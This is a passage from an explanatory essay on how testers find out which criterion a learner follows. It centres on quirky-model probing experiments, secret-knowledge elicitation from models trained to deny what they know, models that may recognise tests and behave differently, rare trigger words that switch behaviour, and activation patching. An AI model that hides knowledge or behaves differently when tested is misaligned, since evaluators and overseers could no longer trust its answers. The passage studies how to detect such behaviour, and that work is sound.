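The floor, from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, averaged 0.53, and the ceiling, from a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts, averaged 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the only change was from Alice's prompts to Bob's, without the step from easy to hard questions. The probes usually detected something closer to the truth than to the model's output.

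The best method recovered 92% of the gap for judging whether a review was positive but 40% for science questions. For questions about capitals and about who wrote a book, the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the floor and ceiling were almost equal and the percentages meant little. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output.

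A tester with an untrusted model could not choose a layer by checking which layer's probe gives the truth on Bob's questions. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using only familiar questions and choosing the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well on them as the best layer's probe. The rule is sensible, but they proposed it after their own results had favoured the middle layers. Trying it on new models would be a fairer test.

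They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the normal pattern of probe readings across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new pattern departed from it. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Part of this result may come from detectors reacting to the name "Bob" instead of to false answers. The name can't explain all of it, because detection was noticeably worse on the three question sets where Bob's behaviour differed little from Alice's, which used the same names.

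Quirky models are still an easier case than the one that worries Friedl and colleagues. Training explicitly taught each quirky model the right answers under one name, whereas a model that only learned to satisfy an evaluator might not represent them as clearly. The experiment shows that a method can recover known truths from models with known faults, but using it on questions nobody can answer means assuming it will work there too.

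Later projects have studied other faults and tried other methods. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Their most effective technique was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without examining the network's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) combines several ways of reading and altering internal activity, and reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases in which the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Counting wrong answers requires knowing the right ones, so this figure also covers only cases that people can already check.

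### Cases outside the test

The quirky models also show how much a learner's criterion can depend on the setting. A tester who used only Alice's prompts would find that the model answers arithmetic questions correctly. That finding would be right for those prompts, but the same model follows another rule when one name in the prompt is changed.

A large test does not solve this if the cases all come from the same place. If a learner follows the target on 300 out of 300 randomly chosen conflict cases, we can be about 95% confident that it follows the proxy on no more than 1% of such cases. "Such cases" means those that the tester might have drawn. Suppose some word makes a model switch criterion, and the word occurs in one prompt in 10,000. The chance that a test of *n* random prompts includes at least one prompt with a feature of frequency *q* is

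1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

which for 300 prompts is about 3%. The tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the word even once. It is much cheaper to guess what might cause a switch, such as a name, a date, a harder question or a different language, and to include cases of each kind on purpose.

A learner can also mix criteria within a single setting. It might report the truth on easy questions and defer to the user on difficult ones, or weigh two cues and follow the stronger. Testers could not identify either pattern from an overall rate of 70% target answers. They can look for a mixture by gradually varying one factor, such as the difficulty of the question or the strength of a cue, and seeing where the answers change. They should also distinguish preference from reliance, because the cue a learner follows in a conflict may not be the one whose removal most harms its performance.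 Some capable models may recognise a test and follow a different criterion during it, in which case even a varied set of cases would show only how they behave when tested.

Several sets of conflict cases are better evidence than one large set if the sets have different weaknesses. If two methods each mislead the tester 10% of the time, both will do so together only 1% of the time when their errors are unrelated, but up to 10% of the time when they share a flaw. Mallen and colleagues make a similar point about probes, which can be useful even when they are no more accurate than other sources, as long as they make different mistakes. Different people could write the sets, using different materials and different kinds of response, as the ape researchers did with looking and helping.

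The number of settings then matters more than the number of items, just as recruiting more children improves a group average more than getting extra answers from the same children. One useful check is to predict what the learner will do in one setting from its results in the other four, and then run the test there.

With artificial networks, testers can also intervene on internal activity. In *activation patching*, they run a network on two inputs, copy part of its activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. For a quirky model, the tester could run the model as Bob on a correct sum and an incorrect one, then copy the activity from which a probe decodes whether the sum is correct. If the probe's output changes but Bob's answer doesn't, the model represents the truth at that point but does not use it to answer as Bob. If the same copying changes Alice's answer,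 the tester has evidence that the network contains two criteria and of where they separate.

The best tool for reading information from a network may not be the best for finding what the network uses. In tests by Mallen and colleagues, an ordinary trained classifier recovered 68% of the gap, and a probe that just took the difference between the average activity for true and false statements recovered 69%. In further experiments, the directions that the second method found had a far greater causal effect on the model's answers than the classifier's did.

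Interventions also have limits. Copied activity can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and another part of the network may compensate for what the tester changed. The tester also tries the intervention on particular inputs, so its result, like the learner's answers, needs checking in other settings. Nobody can copy a belief from one child or chimpanzee to another. The nearest equivalent is to give two groups different experiences before the same test, as Senju did with the blindfolds.
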